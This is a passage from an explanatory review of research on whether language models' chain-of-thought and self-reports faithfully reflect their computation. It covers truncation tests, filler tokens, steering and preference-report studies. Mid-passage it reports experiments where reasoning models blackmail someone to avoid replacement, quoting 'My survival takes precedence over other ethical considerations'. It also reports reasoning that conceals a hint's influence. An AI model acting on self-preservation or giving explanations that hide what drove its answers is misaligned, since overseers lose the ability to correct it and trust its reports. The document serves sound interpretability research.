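A model could pass all four tests and still be unfaithful in some other way. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, and they say they don't know whether their list of possible failures is complete.

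### The area over the curve

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues reduced each truncation experiment to one number. Let s(t) be the share of chains for which the model, given only the first fraction t of its reasoning, chooses the same answer as it does with all of it. Plotted against t, this share forms a curve that ends at 1. The score is the area between the curve and the line at 1:

AOC = 1 − ∫ s(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

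If truncation never changes an answer, the score is 0. A higher score means that answers depend more on the text.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a four-sentence chain of thought. With no reasoning, 4 of its answers match those it gives after the full chain. After one sentence 5 match, after two 7, and after three 9. After all four, all 10 necessarily match. If we plot the fraction of matching answers after each sentence and join the points with straight lines, the four segments have average heights of 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. Each segment covers a quarter of the reasoning, so the area under the curve is 0.25 × 2.80 = 0.70, and the area above it is 0.30.

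Real chains vary in length, so Lanham and colleagues calculated a score for each length and weighted it by how common that length was. Suppose 80% of the chains in the invented sample had four sentences and scored 0.30, and the other 20% had three sentences and scored 0.10. The overall score would be 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26.

A single score doesn't show how many answers changed or where in the chain they changed. In a long chain, a score of 0.30 could mean that 30% of the answers changed at the very end, or that 60% changed halfway through.

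Truncation scores ranged from 0.44 on AQuA to 0.02 on ARC Easy. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on ARC Easy, where accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning. Scores for inserted mistakes were somewhat higher, at 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on ARC Easy.

Truncation scores were only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the truncation score was the second highest, at 0.26. On HellaSwag, a text-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points and the score was 0.12. Reasoning can therefore change many answers without improving accuracy overall.

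### Are larger models less faithful?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer both ways more often than the 13-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. On six tasks, however, the 13-billion-parameter model also depended on its reasoning more than the smaller models did. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, probably because they couldn't yet use it. In a separate experiment on addition, answers stayed the same more often when the models were larger or the sums were easier.

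In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models and found similar trends in some of them. But they noticed that weak models often keep their answer because they favour a particular letter. They corrected for this by dividing the score by how often a model picks the same letter after the options change places. The weakest models then no longer looked very unfaithful, but larger models in the Llama 2 family still did.

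The corrected score also followed accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74 (where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that it measures faithfulness. This seems right, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything will usually keep its answer when the reasoning is removed, whether or not that reasoning accurately described how it reached the answer. The size result is decent evidence that more capable models need the text less on a given task, but not that they describe themselves less accurately.

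### What dependence on the text can show

Lanham and colleagues wrote that post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning which affects the answer can be unfaithful. Suppose a model determines in one forward pass that 91 is not prime by computing 7 × 13, then writes "91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime". Deleting that sentence wouldn't change the answer, even though the sentence gives the real reason for it. A truncation test would give the same result if the model had recalled the answer from a list of primes and made up the calculation afterwards.

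In the opposite case, the answer depends on the text, but the text doesn't say where its content came from. The cosine problem that Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards is one example. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale by giving DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They collected 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times.

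Copying more sentences made the model give the hinted answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Because the written reasoning did affect the answer, a test that checked only for this effect would count as evidence that the reasoning was faithful. But someone reading the reasoning wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

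How much an answer appears to depend on the written reasoning can vary with how the reasoning is edited. Cox and colleagues, whose probes could predict a model's answer before it had written any reasoning, also edited the reasoning of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. One task was to spot anachronisms in sentences about historical events. On this task, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers, while replacing it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed more than half in every model. The models didn't need the written reasoning to reach most of their answers, even though false reasoning could change them.

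### Reasoning models often repair the edit

The mistake test should be interpreted differently for current reasoning models. The 2023 model wrote a few sentences because a prompt told it to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, and the models often check and correct themselves as they write.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The questions were 600 problems in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic that all nine models could solve. At one of five points in each chain, the researchers made one of seven edits. These included a wrong step, a false mathematical "fact", random characters and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The same model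 then continued the chain eight times.

In most conditions, the majority of continuations were still correct for nearly all problems. Edits near the start did more damage, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered worst. The transcripts show that the models responded to the edits, although by the logic of the 2023 test such stable answers would suggest that they had ignored their own text. In one transcript, a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution interrupted a puzzle about a two-digit number. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "Wait, hold on", wrote that the paragraph was about the Civil War, and went back to the puzzle. Across the experiments, expressions of doubt became much more common straight after an edit and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. An unchanged final answer is therefore weak evidence of post-hoc reasoning unless someone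 also reads how the model got back to it.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it was meant to be harmless. In the 2023 test, a drop like this would have suggested that the original wording carried hidden information. Von Recum and colleagues have a simpler explanation that doesn't require hidden information. The paraphrases cut expressions of doubt from about 15% of sentences to 7%, and the models then continued in the same confident style. The chains became about 60% shorter for three of the nine models, but more than tripled in length for two others.

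An edit may also be unlike what the model would write at that point. Macar and colleagues tested this with reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or copied from other reasoning chains, had effects close to zero. Similar sentences that the model had generated at that point in the chain had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A weak response to a handwritten edit may therefore mean only that the model would have been unlikely to write that sentence there.

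Deleting a sentence may also fail to remove its content, because the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the content no longer reappeared. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the blackmail rate hardly changed without them. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and influenced the outcome more.

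Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation did not drive the blackmail, and that the statements were mostly rationalisation. The evidence shows that writing such a sentence made little difference. But as in the example of 91, deleting the statement doesn't remove any motive behind it. The scenario was still in the prompt, so the model could have kept responding to the threat of replacement without saying so.

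### Filler tokens now help some models

The filler result has held up least well. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no gain from replacing the reasoning with dots, and concluded that extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of a chain of thought. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but warned against extending this to larger models.

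More recent models do gain from filler. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, with no reasoning. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to show a measurable gain from filler or repeats, so the effect had gone unnoticed for some time. But on generated arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 gained nothing from filler, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32%.

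In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on problems with known intermediate values. Filler raised accuracy most on short systems of equations, from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On adding two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%.

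The researchers used a method called the logit lens to see what the models were computing. It converts the internal state at an early or middle layer into token scores, which the model normally does only after its last layer. In the atomic-number problems, the first number was easiest to read at the early filler positions and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

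To find out whether the models use these values, Brauer and colleagues also copied stored internal states from one problem into another, at the filler positions only. The problems in each pair added the same number to different facts; one problem, for example, was "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". After the copying, the answer to the problem the states came from typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and it became the model's answer 13% of the time. The states at the filler positions therefore influence the answer but don't determine it alone.

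This removes the reassurance that the 2023 result seemed to offer. Models can do useful computation over tokens whose text shows no sign of it, and a null result on one model can't replace a test on another. Researchers don't always have to supply the filler. When given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. Counting in this way raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

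In the same experiments, when DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down. When it had to answer immediately, the same values formed in a single forward pass, with later steps in later layers. A written solution to these problems could therefore list steps that the model also takes when it writes nothing. Removing the text might leave the answer unchanged even if the steps accurately described the model's computation.

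### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

The first section described small models that often had an answer well before they stopped reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage of the reasoning, they estimated the model's eventual answer by using probes trained on its activations, by cutting the reasoning off and forcing an answer, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the text so far had indicated a final answer.

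The results depended on the type of question. On MMLU-Redux, which largely tests recall, probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which internal and text-based predictions improved during the reasoning, where 0 means equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes could generally predict the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models, which fits the size trend from 2023.

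Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in writing after a probe can already predict its answer from the activations. But in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. So expressed doubt does carry some information about internal uncertainty, although the researchers found no consistent link between when doubt appeared in the text and when the probe's prediction shifted.

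Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked how abruptly an answer forms. They made gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B answer after every sentence of their reasoning, and kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The researchers call the point where this largest rise occurs the commitment boundary. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Unlike Boppana and colleagues, they found that the timing depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

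Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered the same share after it. They describe the later reasoning as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer.

That word is too strong for the data. With half of the later numbers altered, the model kept its answer only 72% of the time, so its answer must still have depended on that text. The comparison is also uneven, because the model saw only the altered text up to the boundary in the first condition but had the whole chain, including an intact first part, in the second. The experiment does support the claims that the early part is enough to produce the answer and that damage to it matters more than damage to the later part.

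Another problem is that the words added to force an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", push the model to commit when it might have gone on thinking. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what a model would answer if stopped at that point, and that the rest of the reasoning might still affect its confidence or a later turn of the conversation.

Truncation can also happen by accident. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With reasoning mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model recommended walking in 45–95% of runs, depending on the system prompt, which made reasoning seem to help. But many runs had no answer to score. Jo read 35 of these and found that 31 had hit the limit before the reasoning was finished, so the scoring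 had in effect counted unfinished reasoning as an avoided mistake. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no run was cut off, and the model recommended walking in 85–100% of runs, much the same as without reasoning mode.

Jo also found preliminary signs that the model leaned towards walking before it stated an answer. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, read "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. Those 15 runs included five of the six that ended in "drive", which suggests that an early leaning can change. The method was very sensitive to the wording of the question. Even when the recommendation was already in the text, the second model identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the first model would give.

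### Changing the early answer inside the model

If an early answer shapes the reasoning that follows, changing that answer should change the reasoning too. Researchers test this by steering, or adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it writes. Cox and colleagues built the pattern from the average difference between the activations that preceded "yes" and "no" answers. Steering with this pattern changed answers more often than steering with equally large patterns in unrelated directions. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but when steered it called the sentence plausible and justified this by claiming that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

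A similar experiment in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external software tool. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, scoring above 0.9 (0.5 is chance) in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Steering at the highest strength reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions. Steering with a pattern taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

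The written reasoning often supported the changed decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally wrote that it had no way to play music. When steered towards using a tool, it still wrote that the request was about playing music and not about the volume, but then treated the volume control as the way to play the song and set the volume to 100. The transcript showed a poor argument but no sign that someone had altered the activations.

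Steering shows that these patterns can influence an answer and the reasons given for it. It is weaker evidence that the answer was determined before the reasoning began, because both teams added the pattern throughout the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also added it during the final answer, so part of the effect may have come from directly making the word "yes" or "no" more likely. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probes still predicted its answers with some success, but steering rarely changed them.

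## Comparing the reasons a model gives with the pattern of its choices

Researchers can edit a chain of thought only if the model has written one, and often a model gives just a choice and a short reason. Far fewer reasons could explain a hundred choices than could explain one. If researchers vary the options systematically, they can estimate how much each property counts in the model's choices, then compare that with how much the model says it counts. This requires no access to the model's activations. Morris and colleagues did the same with people choosing homes.

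### Estimating attribute weights

Suppose a model chooses between two condos for a fictional buyer. The condos differ on five attributes. Each attribute has a weight, which is positive if the buyer wants more of it and negative if the buyer wants less. Researchers rescale every attribute so that 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. The buyer then picks the option with the higher weighted sum:

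score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Here oᵢ is option o's value on attribute i, and ωᵢ is the weight of that attribute. With invented numbers, one choice might look like this:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −80 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −40 |
| Ceiling height | +50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +20 |
| Natural light | +30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +6 |
| Walkability | +20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −10 |
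| Quiet | −60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +6 |

The last column adds up to −18, so the buyer picks B. The main reason is that B is smaller, which few readers would guess. If the floor areas had been equal, A would have won by 22. "It's in a more walkable neighbourhood" would be a plausible reason, but B would still have won if the neighbourhoods had been equally walkable.

Researchers see only the choices, so they have to work backwards to the weights. The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the probability of choosing A as

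P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅))

where dᵢ is the difference between A and B on attribute i. The software looks for the β values that best fit the observed choices. If the smaller condo keeps winning, the β for floor area comes out strongly negative. Because the researchers set the attributes themselves, usually at random, a large β reflects a real influence on the choice and not a coincidence. The β values aren't on the same scale as the model's reported weights, so studies usually compare the two by correlation.

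This kind of regression suits language models unusually well. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the softmax rule for picking the next token is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a utility plus some random noise. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores that the network gives the tokens "A" and "B", then

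log(P(A) / P(B)) = (u(A) − u(B)) / τ

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The regression adds the assumption that this difference in scores is a weighted sum of the differences between the options.

That assumption can fail. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments. Moving an option to a different position in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third, clearly worse option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These changes affected the strength of the models' preferences more than their rankings, which were fairly stable. Estimated weights therefore describe how a model chooses in a particular format.

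The estimated weights also don't show how the model computes its choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds correctly without carrying the 1, and a model could likewise make the choices that adding up weighted attributes would produce without doing that calculation. Comparing reported and estimated weights tests whether a model is right about what influenced its choices, which is only part of what a faithful explanation requires.

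### Training models to have known preferences

A model could accurately report how much weight it gives each factor just by guessing. Most people like large condos, so a model that chooses large condos and says that size matters may be using common sense both times. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to have preferences that nobody could guess. Jan Betley and colleagues had already found that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett's team tested whether models could also report precise quantities.

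The researchers invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. For each agent they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They used the weighted-sum rule to generate 50 choices per agent, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained the finished models further) on all 5,000 choices. The training examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.

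To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each agent and used logistic regression to estimate how heavily they weighted each attribute. They then showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily they had weighted each attribute, without stating their choice. They averaged ten reports per agent. Each choice and each report took place in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't infer their preferences from their earlier choices.

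In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. A third experiment used 100 agents that had not appeared in any training, so the models had to rely on their native preferences, such as their own idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would like.

| Correlation with the weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
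|---|---|---|
| Random weights used to generate the training choices | .84 | .87 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned models | .54 | .50 |
| Reports by the original models, before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after training on correct reports for other agents | .74 | .75 |
| Reports of native preferences, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| Reports of native preferences, after it | .71 | .70 |

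The first row shows that the models had learned the preferences well, though not perfectly. The second shows that they could report those preferences to some extent. With a correlation of .54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights, so they would be misleading about many individual attributes. Some of the mismatch between the reports and the estimated weights may come from error in the estimates, since 50 choices give only a rough idea of five weights.

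The third row is the control for guessing. Fine-tuning hadn't completely replaced the models' original preferences, so a model might have scored above chance by reporting what people usually want. But when the original models were asked about the same decisions, their reports were almost unrelated to the fine-tuned models' weights. This control is close to Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, with a nearly identical model as the outsider.

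Training on correct reports raised the correlations to about .75. People choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' studies did slightly better, without any practice on correct answers. The extra training may have taught the models to draw on their preferences more accurately, or it may have taught them something simpler, such as that a strongly negative weight is an acceptable answer.

The improvement on native preferences is encouraging because training on random weights can't have taught the models what Jean Valjean likes. But a correlation of .71 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge here than it would be for random weights, because the models could be using common sense both to make the choices and to report the weights. Plunkett and colleagues didn't check whether another model could have guessed these weights equally well.

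A model can learn a preference without learning to report it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models and tracked both abilities during training. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the target weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only .25. After 3,000 steps the figures were .92 and .83, although the training included no reports. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. In two of them, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which nobody has explained.

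### Where reasons and choices diverge

Models' reports of their preferences look less accurate when those preferences weren't trained into them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B pairs of options, with each option rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one theme, the models chose the drug with the better five-year outcome for patients, based on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. The models named their choice and then the single attribute that had mattered most.

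The researchers fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems, and it correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on 100 others. For each problem, they multiplied each attribute's estimated weight by the difference between the options on that attribute, as in the last column of the condo table, to find the attribute that contributed most. The models named that attribute only 61% of the time.

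This figure probably understates the agreement. The regression identifies the attribute that most favours the option it predicts. In about a fifth of cases the model chose the other option and would then normally name an attribute that favoured that choice, which counts as a mismatch. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the models named the attribute the regression identified in about 76% of those choices. Naming the second most important attribute also counts as a mismatch, even if the top two are almost equal.

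The models' reports weren't arbitrary. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models named packaging in 0.3% of responses, and the regression identified it as the main driver in 1.6%. Letting a model reason before it chose raised agreement in every theme for the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B. For GPT-5-nano choosing software, for example, it rose from 37% to 55%. Agreement fell for Ministral, but the researchers had to switch to a separately trained version of that model, whose choices were also harder to predict.

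Other studies compare choices with general principles. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, such as whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. They then presented concrete scenarios that forced a choice between the same two principles. For each question, they calculated

D = |P(principle | scenario) − P(principle)|

which is how far the probability of following a principle moves between the general question and the scenarios. On average it moved by .371 for GPT-4.1 and .355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison, because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral.

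Many of these shifts don't show that a model misdescribed itself. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it steered a car into one person to save five, but it refused to swerve when that would kill two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone who accepts one death to save five doesn't have to accept two. The question about looks and money is also about people in general, so a model's answer doesn't commit it to choosing that way itself.

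One of their examples does bear directly on faithfulness. GPT-4.1 first played Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000. It chose a very attractive woman earning $70,000 over an average-looking one earning $90,000. It then played Kate, who has the same looks and income as Peter, and chose the average-looking man earning $90,000 over the very attractive one earning $70,000. When asked why, it said that Kate might value compatibility and long-term stability. But Peter could value those equally, so they can't explain why the choices differed. The relevant difference was apparently gender, which the explanation didn't mention. This is a single pair of prompts with particular names, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

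The measured gap between a model's principles and its choices also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings of the values correlated at about .2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers counted only its decisive answers, the correlation rose to about .7. When the models could avoid choosing in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many, because few decisive answers were left for ranking the values.

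These results are compatible with Plunkett's. His team estimated the weights of five attributes in one kind of decision, then asked about the same attributes in the same kind of decision. A general principle, by contrast, leaves out most of what matters in a concrete case. People who value honesty may still lie to save a life without having misreported their values. A gap between a model's stated principles and its choices shows that general statements are a poor guide to specific choices, but it isn't evidence about whether the model can report why it made a given choice.

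Freedman and Toni's task is closer to Plunkett's, since the report and the regression both concern the attributes of the options. The main difference is that Plunkett's models had been trained on thousands of choices that followed fixed weights, so they had stable weights to report. An ordinary model may have no fixed weight for durability. In that case, its regression coefficient averages over choices it made in different ways, and no single report could be right about all of them.

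It is also unclear how far estimated preferences extend beyond the choice format. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which made twenty models carry out the tasks they picked, objects that Gu and colleagues didn't measure revealed preferences in the economist's sense, because the models' choices had no consequences for them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) offered models outcomes they had preferred in choice tests as a reward for good work. It concluded that coherent preferences in such tests are no evidence that those preferences affect behaviour elsewhere, although directly urging the models to do better did change the quality of their work.

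### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

In the studies above, every attribute except the packaging could reasonably matter. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested the effect of adding irrelevant information. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems with and without a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked useful but didn't change the solution. In half of the versions, the prompt also asked for a complete explanation. Each model answered every version five times, and another model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses against worked solutions.

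When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491 and the share of responses with correct reasoning from 0.579 to 0.459. But the responses were about as likely to contain an explanation (0.932 without the passage, 0.924 with it) and to give a final answer that followed from the written reasoning (0.859 without, 0.846 with).

Akimitsu interprets the model as "faithfully reporting a line of reasoning that the red herring has diverted". This may be right, because the problems take several steps, and models depend more on written reasoning when they can't solve a problem in a single forward pass. If the passage led a model to set up the problem wrongly, and the model then worked through that set-up in writing, its stated reasoning would be faithful even though it was wrong.

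However, the experiment doesn't establish this. The passage could have pushed a model towards a wrong answer in some other way, and the model could then have written a derivation that reached that answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the cosine. The grader would still have seen a coherent text with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. Because coherence is a relation between the written reasoning and the written answer, it can't show whether either of them matches the computation.

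The grades also don't record whether the explanations used the irrelevant passage. When the passage changed the answer, an explanation that openly relied on it would let a reader see what had gone wrong, while one that never mentioned it would leave out a cause. One could test how much of the passage's effect comes through the written reasoning by copying the flawed reasoning into a version of the problem without the passage, as Macar and colleagues did with hints.

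Comparing prompts with and without a request for an explanation doesn't help much either in determining whether the written explanation plays a part in the error. The passage lowered accuracy about as much when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, from 0.552 to 0.436, but 58% of those responses contained one anyway, and 17 of the models reason by default before they answer.

The experiment does provide good evidence that a complete, coherent explanation doesn't show that irrelevant material had no influence on the answer. The models' difficulty ratings didn't reveal the influence either. In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, and they rated the versions with the passage about 0.2 points easier. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and because the models hadn't tried to solve the problems, they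 had no errors to notice.

### Do accurate reports come from stored self-knowledge?

Plunkett's fine-tuned models could report weights that they had never been given in writing. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices might have taught the models, as a side effect, to describe those choices correctly without looking inward. They don't claim that the models observed their own decision-making.

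Two of the team, Morris and Plunkett (2025), later developed this objection in the essay *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They distinguish two ways in which training could lead to an accurate report. It could give the model a preference, which then causes the report. Or it could change the preference and the report separately, so that the report is correct but doesn't depend on the preference. They call the second case causal bypassing. Their human example is someone who has read that people generally judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person could correctly say that they do this too, without having noticed themselves doing it.

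In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think the study has strong controls against guessing, but agree that the reports may come from a stored fact. They add that the reports describe stable traits, not the computation in any one forward pass. An outsider who watched enough of the model's choices could also estimate the weights, as the study's researchers did, so the result is only limited evidence of privileged access.

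Jack Lindsey reads the evidence more favourably in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He cites an experiment in which researchers used only activation steering to make a model risk-seeking. The model could still report the tendency, which Lindsey takes as a sign that such self-knowledge is at least partly introspective. But bypassing is possible here too, because the steering might push the model towards risky choices and, separately, towards the word "risk-seeking".

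The best evidence on bypassing comes from inside the models. If choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, they should depend on the same parameters. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with adapters, small sets of extra parameters that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. They trained 32 pairs, each on a new character's choices. One adapter in each pair was built on the version of Qwen3-32B that gave good reports, and the other on the earlier version that gave poor ones. Both produced accurate choices.

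They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was .34 for the good reporters and .08 for the poor ones. In both groups, the reports relied most on layer 38 of the model's 64 layers. The choices also relied most on layer 38 among good reporters, but on layer 49 among poor ones.

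These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Poor reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as good ones to recover the same share of the effect.

A model's ability to report a preference seems to depend on where in the network the preference is stored. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it couldn't report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much better, but training only later layers didn't help. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language abilities to use it. This would explain how a model can choose well but describe its preferences badly.

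In this setting, complete bypassing looks unlikely for the good reporters as a group. The evidence is weaker for any individual model, because the similarity scores varied widely and the two groups overlapped. Within a single model, reports were more accurate for characters whose choices and reports shared more parameters, but the correlation was only .20. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a good reporter with a low similarity score could be a "correct confabulator". Their test used Qwen3 adapters with simple linear preferences, and nobody has run it on GPT-4o.

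A model's choices and its reports could draw on the same stored preference without the model observing any of its decisions. For example, it could store the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, use it to choose between condos, and look it up again when asked about his preferences. The report would then depend on the real cause of the choices, but it would be the same whichever two condos were in the prompt. In Plunkett's experiment, the model didn't state a choice when it reported its weights. Neither study altered the computation behind a particular decision to see whether the report changed.

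An accurate report of a stable preference may be enough to show what a model generally responds to. It would be less useful for explaining a single answer, because it wouldn't mention a hint or an irrelevant passage that influenced the model only once. Morris and Plunkett also warn that stored self-knowledge may fail in situations unlike those in training, since training can't cover every context.

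## Whether models can observe their own internal states

Plunkett's models may have reported their attribute weights from stored facts about themselves. To test whether a model can observe its own states, researchers need to know what state it is in when it reports on it, for example by creating that state themselves.

### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, with a method known as concept injection. Researchers add a pattern that represents a known concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it notices anything and what it is. To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

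v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

h′ = h + α · v(bread)

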